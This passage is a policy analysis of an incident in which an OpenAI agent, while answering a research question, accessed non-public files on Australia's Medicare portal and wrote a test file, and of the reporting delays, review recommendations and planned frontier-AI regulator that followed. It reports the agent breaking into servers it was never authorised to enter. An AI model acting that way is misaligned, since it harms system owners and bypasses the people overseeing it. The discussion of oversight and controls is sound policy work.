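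Services Australia built the portal to share data publicly, and anyone could download figures from it anonymously (Novaknown, *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later*, 2026), so some of what the agent retrieved was already public. However, the government said the agent had also accessed non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI later told Services Australia that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or login details, deleted any data, or kept a way to regain access.

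When Albanese revealed the breach on 24 September, he said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this, but OpenAI had reported the test file to Services Australia two weeks before Albanese's announcement. Albanese was right on this point, and OpenAI had told the agency more than it told the public.

An OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems in June, including the Medicare portal, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

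Albanese called the direct consequences "minor", which is fair as far as privacy is concerned, but added that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. The agent's behaviour is worrying because nobody had asked it to attack anything. It broke into a server while trying to answer a mundane research question. An agent that behaved the same way towards a hospital's records could do much more damage.

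### Ninety-two days

The institute heard about the breach on 19 September, 92 days after it happened. The table divides that time into stages, using Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not notice the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI knows but does not tell Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| OpenAI's email waits in a public inbox | 10 to 11 September | 1 |
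| Services Australia checks the report and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 11 to 15 September | 4 |
| The news reaches the institute and the Prime Minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days. The split of those 83 days between its two stages is approximate, because its security team had documented the incident by 12 August but may have found it slightly earlier.

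In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found the Medicare breach, which it might otherwise have taken much longer to notice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, described the Medicare breach as the latest of several incidents that the company had not known about for months.

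OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, writing to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. In five paragraphs, OpenAI presented the matter as a "security vulnerability" and offered to brief the agency and supply evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

Services Australia's cybersecurity team checked that inbox once a day and opened the email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, the team began testing whether the weakness was real. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability", and staff started repairs while the investigation continued. On 15 September they confirmed the weakness and told the Australian Signals Directorate.

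The Prime Minister's office, the institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who leads the government's response to major cyber incidents, heard four days later. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after OpenAI had offered a briefing. The tabled messages show that by then government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

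Earlier that month Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it, although OpenAI's security team did. Either way, a government can't rely on meetings with a company's leaders to learn about such incidents.

### What the institute knew and did

The institute played no part in discovering the breach or in the first response to it. The Australian Signals Directorate, one of the institute's technical partners, knew about the breach four days before the institute did. This is odd because the government had set up the institute to understand advanced AI models, and OpenAI said in its email that one of its models was responsible.

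Services Australia's staff most likely treated the email as a report of a weak website. They checked the weakness, fixed it and told the cyber agency, as a security team normally would. An AI specialist would have asked different questions, such as what OpenAI had told the agent to do, whether the agent had ignored an instruction, and whether other copies of the model had done the same thing elsewhere.

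None of the memoranda the government has published would have required OpenAI to notify the institute. The memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft set no reporting deadline, so OpenAI could have signed the same text and still waited until September.

Earlier notification would probably not have changed what happened to the Medicare data, because the agent had finished before anyone noticed. It could have mattered a great deal if the agent had kept its access, or if the other three systems had held more sensitive information.

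After 19 September, the institute joined the rapid review of the incident. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review, and PM&C's *Terms of Reference* lists the institute as one of four collaborators, with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia. The government has not published what the institute contributed.

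### OpenAI's apology and its evidence to Parliament

In an apology published on 29 September, OpenAI wrote, "We also should have handled our response better." It said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

The explanation is believable because early accounts of a security incident often contain mistakes. But after investigating for four weeks, OpenAI sent five paragraphs, and Services Australia had to ask for the supporting evidence. OpenAI could have given the agency nearly as much information in a short warning in August.

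In early October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which also heard from Anthropic. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Kwon apologised for the breach and described stronger security protocols and new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents.

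Supporters of the existing arrangements can point out that a senior executive answered to Parliament within two weeks of the breach becoming public, and that this didn't require a new law. The committee could hear OpenAI describe its new measures, but it had no technical means of checking them. The institute is better equipped to check them and can ask OpenAI to demonstrate that they work, but OpenAI can refuse.

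### What the rapid review recommended

PM&C published the terms of reference on 24 September, the day Albanese revealed the breach. They asked whether the government's laws, governance and information-sharing arrangements were "fit-for purpose" for a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C wanted recommendations in five areas:

- what people should have to report, to whom, and how serious an incident should be before they must
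- how government agencies share information and escalate an incident
- what AI companies must tell the government, and how they should cooperate during an incident
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement are adequate
- how to protect government networks from AI

The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. Three deal directly with the conduct of AI developers.

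Recommendation 3 is that the government consider making incident reports compulsory, with a deadline. The reports would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents that involve agents. The Medicare breach had minor consequences, so a rule limited to serious damage might have missed it. Including misaligned behaviour would cover the breach because OpenAI's agent did something its developer had not authorised.

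Under recommendation 4, the government would explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, for example by protecting developers and others who disclose them. These protections would be based on the existing "Limited Use" protections, which restrict how the government may use what a company tells its cyber agencies about an attack. A developer that catches an agent probing a bank's website without getting in may not report the near miss if it expects the report to become evidence against it.

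Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consult the Australian Federal Police, Home Affairs and other agencies on two criminal law options, which the government could combine. The first is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The second, as Bot Mutiny reports, is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a developer would commit if its model behaved harmfully and the developer had not done what it reasonably could to stop this.

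The second option addresses the difficulty of prosecuting a breach that nobody intended. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person intended or knew, so prosecutors may have nobody to charge if an agent breaks into a server and no employee wanted it to. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said a company should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a failure-to-prevent offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

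OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach, the Guardian reported. According to Information Age, a journalist asked Albanese at the 10 November press conference whether this was because OpenAI had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly. He also avoided saying whether the June incident would have breached his proposed laws. Toby Walsh wants to go further than the review and make the people in charge of AI companies criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

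Recommendations 4 and 8 could work against each other, because the threat of prosecution gives a company a reason to keep quiet about incidents that protection for disclosures encourages it to report. The government could reconcile them by protecting the contents of reports made promptly but still allowing prosecutors to use evidence they obtain in other ways. Much will depend on how the Attorney-General's Department drafts this.

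None of these recommendations created a legal duty. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no reporting rule and no start date. A government can accept a recommendation to "consider" a measure and still decide against it. Albanese went further the same day, promising a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly.

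### The unpublished findings

The government released the recommendations but not the review's findings. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. That is a good reason to withhold a description of weak points in government systems, but a less convincing one to withhold who knew what and when, because Gallagher tabled much of that information thirteen days later.

Publishing the findings would be useful partly because agencies involved in the government's response helped to review it. Services Australia, which had taken nine days to get the news to the Prime Minister's office, was one of them, and the Australian Signals Directorate was in a similar position. Excluding them would have been foolish because they had the necessary knowledge, but readers cannot tell whether the review was hard enough on them. People outside government also cannot check Marles's claim that the report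 showed Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now".

The terms of reference covered how well the government had prepared and responded, but they also left out why OpenAI's agent behaved as it did. The public still has only OpenAI's account of that. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that understanding why AI systems misbehave requires thorough investigations, and that current rules do not reliably ensure that independent ones take place.

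The institute would be an obvious choice to carry out such investigations if it had the staff. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set clear capability requirements for people who test high-risk models or investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan.

### Would legal powers have brought earlier notice?

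Critics of the advisory model can argue that an institute without powers could not have learned of the breach sooner, because tests of OpenAI's public products would not have revealed an internal agent. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after such incidents. OpenAI decided to finish its investigation before reporting the breach, and the institute had no way to make it report sooner.

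Australia's existing general duty to report data breaches, set out in the Privacy Act, applies to the organisation that holds the personal information. It would not have obliged OpenAI to report what its agent had done to someone else's server, and there is no sign that the agent reached personal information.

OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, 29 days after discovering the incident. If developers had been legally required to report incidents within three days of discovery, the government would have heard by about 15 August. But if the three days had started only when a company finished investigating, OpenAI could have emailed when it did and still complied.

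Overseas experience with reporting laws gives limited support to the case for legal duties. California requires developers to report some incidents, but according to GovAI, officials there said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about that breach, which suggests that reporting rules can lead companies to disclose incidents, though OpenAI might have told them anyway. The public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government testers.

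A reporting deadline would not have shortened the first stage, which was the longest at 54 days, because OpenAI couldn't report what it hadn't noticed. To shorten that stage, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run, or at least to review the records soon afterwards. Giving the institute all of a regulator's other powers, but not the power to impose such a requirement, would not have shortened it.

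An institute without powers might also have learned of the breach sooner. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and there is no public evidence that the company planned to hide it. A memorandum asking for a preliminary warning within a few days might have worked about as well as a law, if OpenAI had honoured it. The case for a legal requirement rests more on companies that would prefer not to report, and on incidents embarrassing enough to tempt them to stay silent.

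### Was it an ordinary cybersecurity failure?

Others may see the breach mainly as a failure of ordinary cybersecurity, because the weakness was in a government website and a human hacker could also have found it. On this view, better maintenance would have stopped the agent regardless of OpenAI's failures, and Australia needs secure computers more than it needs an AI law.

The government partly accepted this. In late September it ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). Burke said in November that the government should use AI to find weaknesses "before others do". This would help against every kind of intruder, including agents whose developers will never be subject to an Australian regulator.

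The handling of OpenAI's email over the next nine days also looks like an ordinary failure. OpenAI reported a security problem through a public channel, and the message moved slowly through Services Australia, a large agency, and then through the federal government. New powers over OpenAI would not have made Services Australia check its inbox more often or call the institute.

But this reading explains only nine of the 92 days, and it treats OpenAI as an outside researcher reporting a fault, when OpenAI's own agent had exploited it. The company had records of the agent's task and actions that Services Australia could not have reconstructed from its server. Fixing the portal did not protect other websites from the agent, and only OpenAI could stop it from doing the same thing to them.

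The government could fix its own part of the delay without waiting for Parliament. It could give AI developers a contact point that staff monitor around the clock, and instruct agencies to forward any report of a misbehaving model to the institute the same day. Services Australia already had a security operations centre that operated all night, but OpenAI had emailed its report to a different address. The centre's analysts were investigating the report by 14 September.

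## The case for binding rules on frontier developers, and the planned regulator

Supporters of the third position would leave hospitals, employers and shops under existing law, and put new duties only on the few companies that build the most capable AI models. Albanese announced such duties in November 2026. He had started moving towards binding rules in July, about two months before his government learned of the Medicare breach.

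### The July speech and the national standards

In his speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese argued that governments had acted too late on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He thought Australia had more influence this time because AI companies need land, energy and computing power, and Australia can set conditions for building there. He warned that this influence would shrink once companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want".

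Albanese promised Australian Standards for AI, which would be mandatory national rules, and aimed to bring the legislation to Parliament in early 2027. Most of the detail was about data centres. Large new ones would have to underwrite new power supplies, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and minimise their water use. Companies would also need to let Australian artists and journalists control whether their work trains AI, and at what price. In a release that day, he mentioned safety only briefly among the requirements the standards would cover. SBS reported that the standards would extend to education and training, workplace rights and productivity.

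Albanese gave the new Office of AI in his department the job of coordinating the standards' design, working with Ayres and Charlton. He compared this to how earlier governments handled civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. Both fields now have specialist regulators, but in July he did not propose one for AI. The office can draft rules and settle disagreements between ministers, but it can't enforce anything.

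Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a significant change of policy. The change was significant for data centres, because the government's existing expectations would become legal requirements, but it was smaller for safety. Albanese said he did not want to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia could lose investment as a result.

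Five days before the speech, however, Charlton had indicated that the government was already considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a news summary on the independent MP's website. He divided the government's safety work between everyday harms and frontier risks. The government's interest in binding rules therefore predates the breach, but the breach probably explains why the duties announced in November concentrate on security, incident reports and outside testing.

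### Why bind only the frontier developers

The best argument for this approach is that some dangers arise before anyone has bought or used a model. The agent that got into the Medicare portal was internal to OpenAI, so the regulators of medicines, banks and consumer markets had no reason to look at it. Better advice from the institute would not have given them a reason.

A rule for frontier developers would also affect very few companies, and they can afford lawyers and security staff. Small businesses would have no new records to keep, which would remove one of the main complaints about the 2024 guardrails. The rule would overlap less with existing duties, too. A bank that uses AI already answers to several regulators, but none of them supervises how a developer trains a frontier model.

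A single model may be part of a bank's chatbot, a hospital's diagnostic tool and software that thousands of small firms use. If the model has a dangerous fault, its developer can fix it once for all of these customers, who usually can't fix it themselves because they have no access to the model's inner workings.

The Productivity Commission objected to treating general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of their use, and rules for frontier developers take a similar approach. Supporters can answer with the commission's own test, which allows AI-specific law where existing or technology-neutral law would not reduce a risk enough. No general Australian law required OpenAI to tell Services Australia what its agent had done.

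Parliament could fix that gap without an AI-specific law, by requiring any company whose software enters someone else's computer without permission to tell the owner promptly. It would be much harder to write a general law that gives testers access to unreleased AI models, since few other products need anything like it. The case for an AI-specific law is therefore stronger for testing than for incident reports.

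### The six obligations

Albanese announced the duties on 10 November, along with the rapid review's recommendations. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six. Frontier developers would have to:

1. Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. This appears to include models that a company is still training or uses only internally. The controls might limit an agent's access to the internet or stop thieves from copying a model, but the government has not said what it would require.
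2. Identify and reduce major risks from their models. The government has not explained which risks are major, so it is unclear whether biased or inaccurate advice would count, or only dangers such as help with cyberattacks.
3. Notify the government of incidents quickly. So describes these as cybersecurity incidents, while Xinhua reports a duty to notify the government of "incidents" in general. Under the narrower version, a developer might not have to report a model that deceived its testers but broke into nothing.
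4. Allow independent evaluation of their models. The law would need to say whether evaluators can test a model before its release, test it without its usual safeguards, and test models that the company never sells.
5. Publish safety and security frameworks and keep to them. In these documents, a company explains how it governs itself, manages risk and informs the public. Each company would presumably write its own, so the duty would achieve little unless the regulator could reject a weak framework.
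6. Adapt to new standards as the technology changes. This answers Charlton's complaint in November 2025 that any rules would be out of date within a year. Parliament could put the lasting duties in an Act and let officials revise the technical details.

The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). That wording won't go out of date as quickly as the computing thresholds that the industry department considered in 2024. But companies need to know whether the law applies to them, so the bill will need a test, a list, or a regulator with the power to decide. Under this definition, a developer that fell behind its rivals might also escape the duties while selling a model as dangerous as those the duties covered a year earlier.

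The duties would apply to frontier companies operating in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their products to Australians, so they should be easy to include. It would be harder to include a foreign laboratory that puts a powerful model online for anyone to download and does no other business in Australia. Australians could use the model as they liked, but the laboratory could argue that it does not operate in Australia.

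Much of the plan is still undecided, as the table shows.

| Matter | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Binding duties for frontier developers | Government policy, but Parliament has to pass an Act |
| A separate regulator | Announced, but does not exist in law |
| Wording of the duties | Outline only |
| Companies covered | General description, with no published threshold |
| Penalties | "Significant", with no amounts |
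| Timing | In July, ministers aimed for early 2027; in November, they gave no date |
| Cost to companies | No published estimate |
| Criminal offence for failing to prevent harm | Under consideration, separately from the six duties |

The six duties would form part of the Australian AI Standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, so the early 2027 target for that legislation probably still applies to them. But EconoTimes reported that the government had not set a date for introducing the bill and would do more work and consultation before giving further details.

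No draft bill or consultation paper seems to have followed by early December. The government can move quickly, as it did in the last stages of the digital duty of care. But it needed the Greens' votes for that law, and they may want tougher AI rules than Albanese has announced.

### How the regulator and the institute would divide the work

Broadly, the institute would provide technical knowledge and the regulator would use legal powers. For example, the institute's testers might find that an unreleased model can break into hospital computers despite its safeguards. At present, the institute can tell the developer, warn the Australian Signals Directorate and advise ministers. Under the plan, it could also give the results to the regulator, which would decide whether the developer had done enough to reduce a major risk and could penalise the developer if it had not.

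The regulator might still be unable to stop the developer from releasing the model, because none of the six duties mentions such a power. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. They include the lack of a "power to stop" and of stronger safeguards for "irreversible release", in which a developer lets people download a model and can never recall it. Fines may deter a careful company from releasing a dangerous model this way, but they can't retrieve the copies. The Australian plan deals at least partly with several of the other gaps on the committee's list, such as access to models and incident reporting.

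It is also unclear who would do the testing. Officials expect the institute to carry out independent assessments, but it would need far more money to test every frontier model thoroughly. Private evaluators could do some of the work at the developers' expense, though the regulator would be wise to choose them, since developers might prefer lenient ones.

Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence suggested another approach in a letter to Albanese on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert inside OpenAI might have learned about the Medicare breach in August, or asked earlier why nobody was checking the agent's records. But experts who work with a company's employees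 every day may become reluctant to criticise them. Australia would also need the company's agreement or an enforceable law to place experts there.

Reports differ on who would receive incident notices. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, names the regulator, while Xinhua refers only to the government. The choice is important because OpenAI's September email took nine days to reach the institute. Several bodies may need the same report for different reasons:

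- The Australian Signals Directorate needs technical details immediately so that it can protect other computers.
- The institute needs records of what the model was told to do and what it did.
- The regulator needs evidence of whether the company broke the law.

One contact point could pass each report to all three within minutes. But a company that expects a penalty may have its lawyers edit the report first, which would delay the information the directorate needs most. The law could require a short warning within hours and a full account later.

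The government also has to decide whether the institute should stay in the industry department. If the institute stays, the conflict between promoting AI and checking it will remain. If it joins the regulator, it can pass on its findings more easily, but developers may become more cautious in the voluntary exchanges that Anthropic and Microsoft have agreed to. Developers would have less reason to refuse those exchanges if the law already gave the institute access to their models.

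### What returns from the 2024 scheme

The six duties revive some of the ten guardrails, but only for frontier developers.

| 2024 guardrail | In the November 2026 plan? |
|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Partly, through published frameworks |
| 2. Risk management | Yes, for major risks from frontier models |
| 3. Data and security | Security only |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Partly, through independent evaluation |
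| 5. Human oversight | Not listed |
| 6. Informing people | Not listed |
| 7. Challenge | Not listed |
| 8. Supply chain | Not listed, although published frameworks may help deployers |
| 9. Records | Not listed, although evaluators would need them |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Partly; outsiders would evaluate models, but perhaps not before release |

The plan omits some guardrails, including those that would have helped people directly by telling them when AI made a decision about them and giving them a way to complain. The government has mostly kept the duties that help outsiders understand and control a model.

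The new plan is stricter than the 2024 proposal in two ways. Developers would have to report incidents to the government, whereas under the 2024 supply chain guardrail deployers would have reported problems to developers. Developers would also have to let outsiders evaluate their models, whereas under the 2024 proposal they might have carried out their own conformity assessments. But the November list omits the 2024 proposal's requirement that developers tell the government when they train a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities, so the government might not know that a model exists until its developer releases it or reports an incident.

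The new plan leaves out every organisation that only uses AI, including banks, hospitals and employers. It also leaves out companies that make specialised high-risk tools, and developers whose general-purpose models are not among the most capable.

Under the 2024 proposal, the Australian software company and the supermarket would both have had duties to test or monitor the recruitment tool, and the supermarket would also have had to tell applicants about it. The November plan would give neither company any new duties, but it would place some on the American company that supplies the underlying model, if that model is advanced enough.

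The American company would have to look for major risks and let evaluators test its model. An evaluator might find that the model ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and the American company might fix it. But the bias could just as easily come from the software company's own data, which nobody would have to check. And if the software company had built the tool on a small, free model, the plan might not cover anyone involved.

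The November plan would be more useful if the tool misbehaved as the Medicare agent did. If the supermarket asked the tool to verify applicants' work histories, for example, and it broke into a former employer's staff records to do so, the American developer might have to report the incident and show that it had reasonable controls. But the developer would first have to find out, and the supermarket would have no duty to tell it.

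### Everyday harms and prevention

The recruitment example supports the objection that the plan is too narrow. A badly designed ranking tool is far more likely to harm a rejected applicant than a rogue frontier model is. The government can reply that it never meant the six duties to cover everything, since Charlton's other area of work was everyday harms and ministers announced their priorities for those in July. This reply is convincing for chatbots and social media, because the digital duty of care is already law. It is much less convincing for hiring, because the July priorities promised only that employers, unions and government would discuss AI at work.

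Others doubt that the duties would prevent even frontier incidents. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), a collection of comments from Monash University, the software researcher Chetan Arora called the plan "a genuinely good first step" but pointed out that incident reports arrive after the damage. Arora thought OpenAI's agent had a vague goal and no instruction to stop when a website blocked it.

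Arora wants developers to write down what each agent they deploy may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. An agent would have to stop and report back whenever a system denied it access. Before deploying a particularly powerful agent, the developer would also have to explain why the task needed one. Arora compares this with a safety case, the written argument that a system is safe, which engineers in some high-risk fields must produce before they can use the system.

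This would be a useful addition, and the government could probably fit it under the duties on security and risk. Developers would also need technical controls, such as software that blocks an agent from websites it doesn't need, because an agent may ignore written limits. Kwon told the parliamentary committee that after the breach, OpenAI introduced extra monitoring so that its staff could stop training if a model used the internet in a way it shouldn't. The regulator could check that such monitoring works and require it of OpenAI's competitors.

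### Foreign companies and legal responsibility

Most frontier developers are based overseas, and Australia has struggled to enforce its laws against foreign technology companies. Clearview AI ignored Australians' privacy with few consequences because it had no office in the country. OpenAI and Anthropic have more to lose because they have Australian customers, and Anthropic also wants to build or rent data centre capacity in Australia. A company that refused to pay a fine could put such plans at risk.

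The committee's October letter suggested using this influence directly, by requiring any company that wanted to train its models in Australia to let security agencies see them early, Xinhua reported. The committee's final report in November supported local training, with conditions on the companies involved, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, went further, saying the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, So reports.

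Arabia's claim is too strong, because Australia can also fine a company for what it does in the Australian market. If the new penalties rose with global revenue, as penalties can under the digital duty of care, even a very large company would notice them. But Arabia is right that a country with frontier data centres has more ways to put pressure on developers. Australia would have the least influence over a laboratory that neither sells nor builds anything there, and a reporting duty would be hard to enforce against that laboratory even if the Act clearly covered it.

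Critics also want the law to be clearer about who is responsible for harm. Geoff Webb, another Monash researcher, said the people and companies who create and deploy autonomous systems should be legally responsible for what those systems do. Otherwise, he argued, they have too little reason to take care. Toby Walsh wants criminal liability for the people who run AI companies.

A criminal offence could punish executives who knowingly ignored a danger. A right to compensation would help people harmed by an agent, whereas a fine from the regulator would normally go to the government. The six duties do not directly punish executives or compensate victims. The government is considering a "failure to prevent" offence separately and has not promised to adopt it.

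It is reasonable to set up the regulator before lawyers have worked out a new criminal offence. Prosecutors would also find it easier to show that a company had failed to take reasonable steps if the regulator had already set out what those steps were. There is less reason to delay on compensation, because Parliament has just given users a right to sue under the digital duty of care. The government could consider a similar right for people harmed when a frontier developer breaks its duties.

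### Government power and investment

Early access to unreleased models would also give the government considerable power. A security agency could use a model that is good at finding software flaws to repair Australian hospitals' computers or to spy on people. Companies might also worry about leaks, since models are very expensive to build and a thief could copy one from a government computer.

Parliament could reduce these dangers by limiting what agencies may do with a model and by having them test it on the developer's own computers. It could also supervise the standards that the sixth duty would let officials update, because either house can usually overturn rules that officials make under an Act. The committee's final report recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Such a committee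 would be most useful if some of its members could see confidential test results, because the public often won't see them.

Some people fear that new rules will drive investment away, as Albanese warned in July, but the companies have so far given little public sign of this. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation, and Kwon had already told the committee that it would support mandatory incident reports. Supporting rules in principle is easy before anyone has seen the penalties, and OpenAI had good reason to cooperate after the breach. But developers with large security teams already do much of what the six duties describe, so compliance may cost them little compared with what they spend on training models.

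Uncertainty may be the bigger deterrent to investment. Computer Weekly reported that Anthropic had warned that its planned Australian investments depended on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations. A published bill would help clarify those obligations, even if Anthropic disliked parts of it. Arabia identified copyright licensing, not safety rules, as the main barrier to training AI models in Australia.
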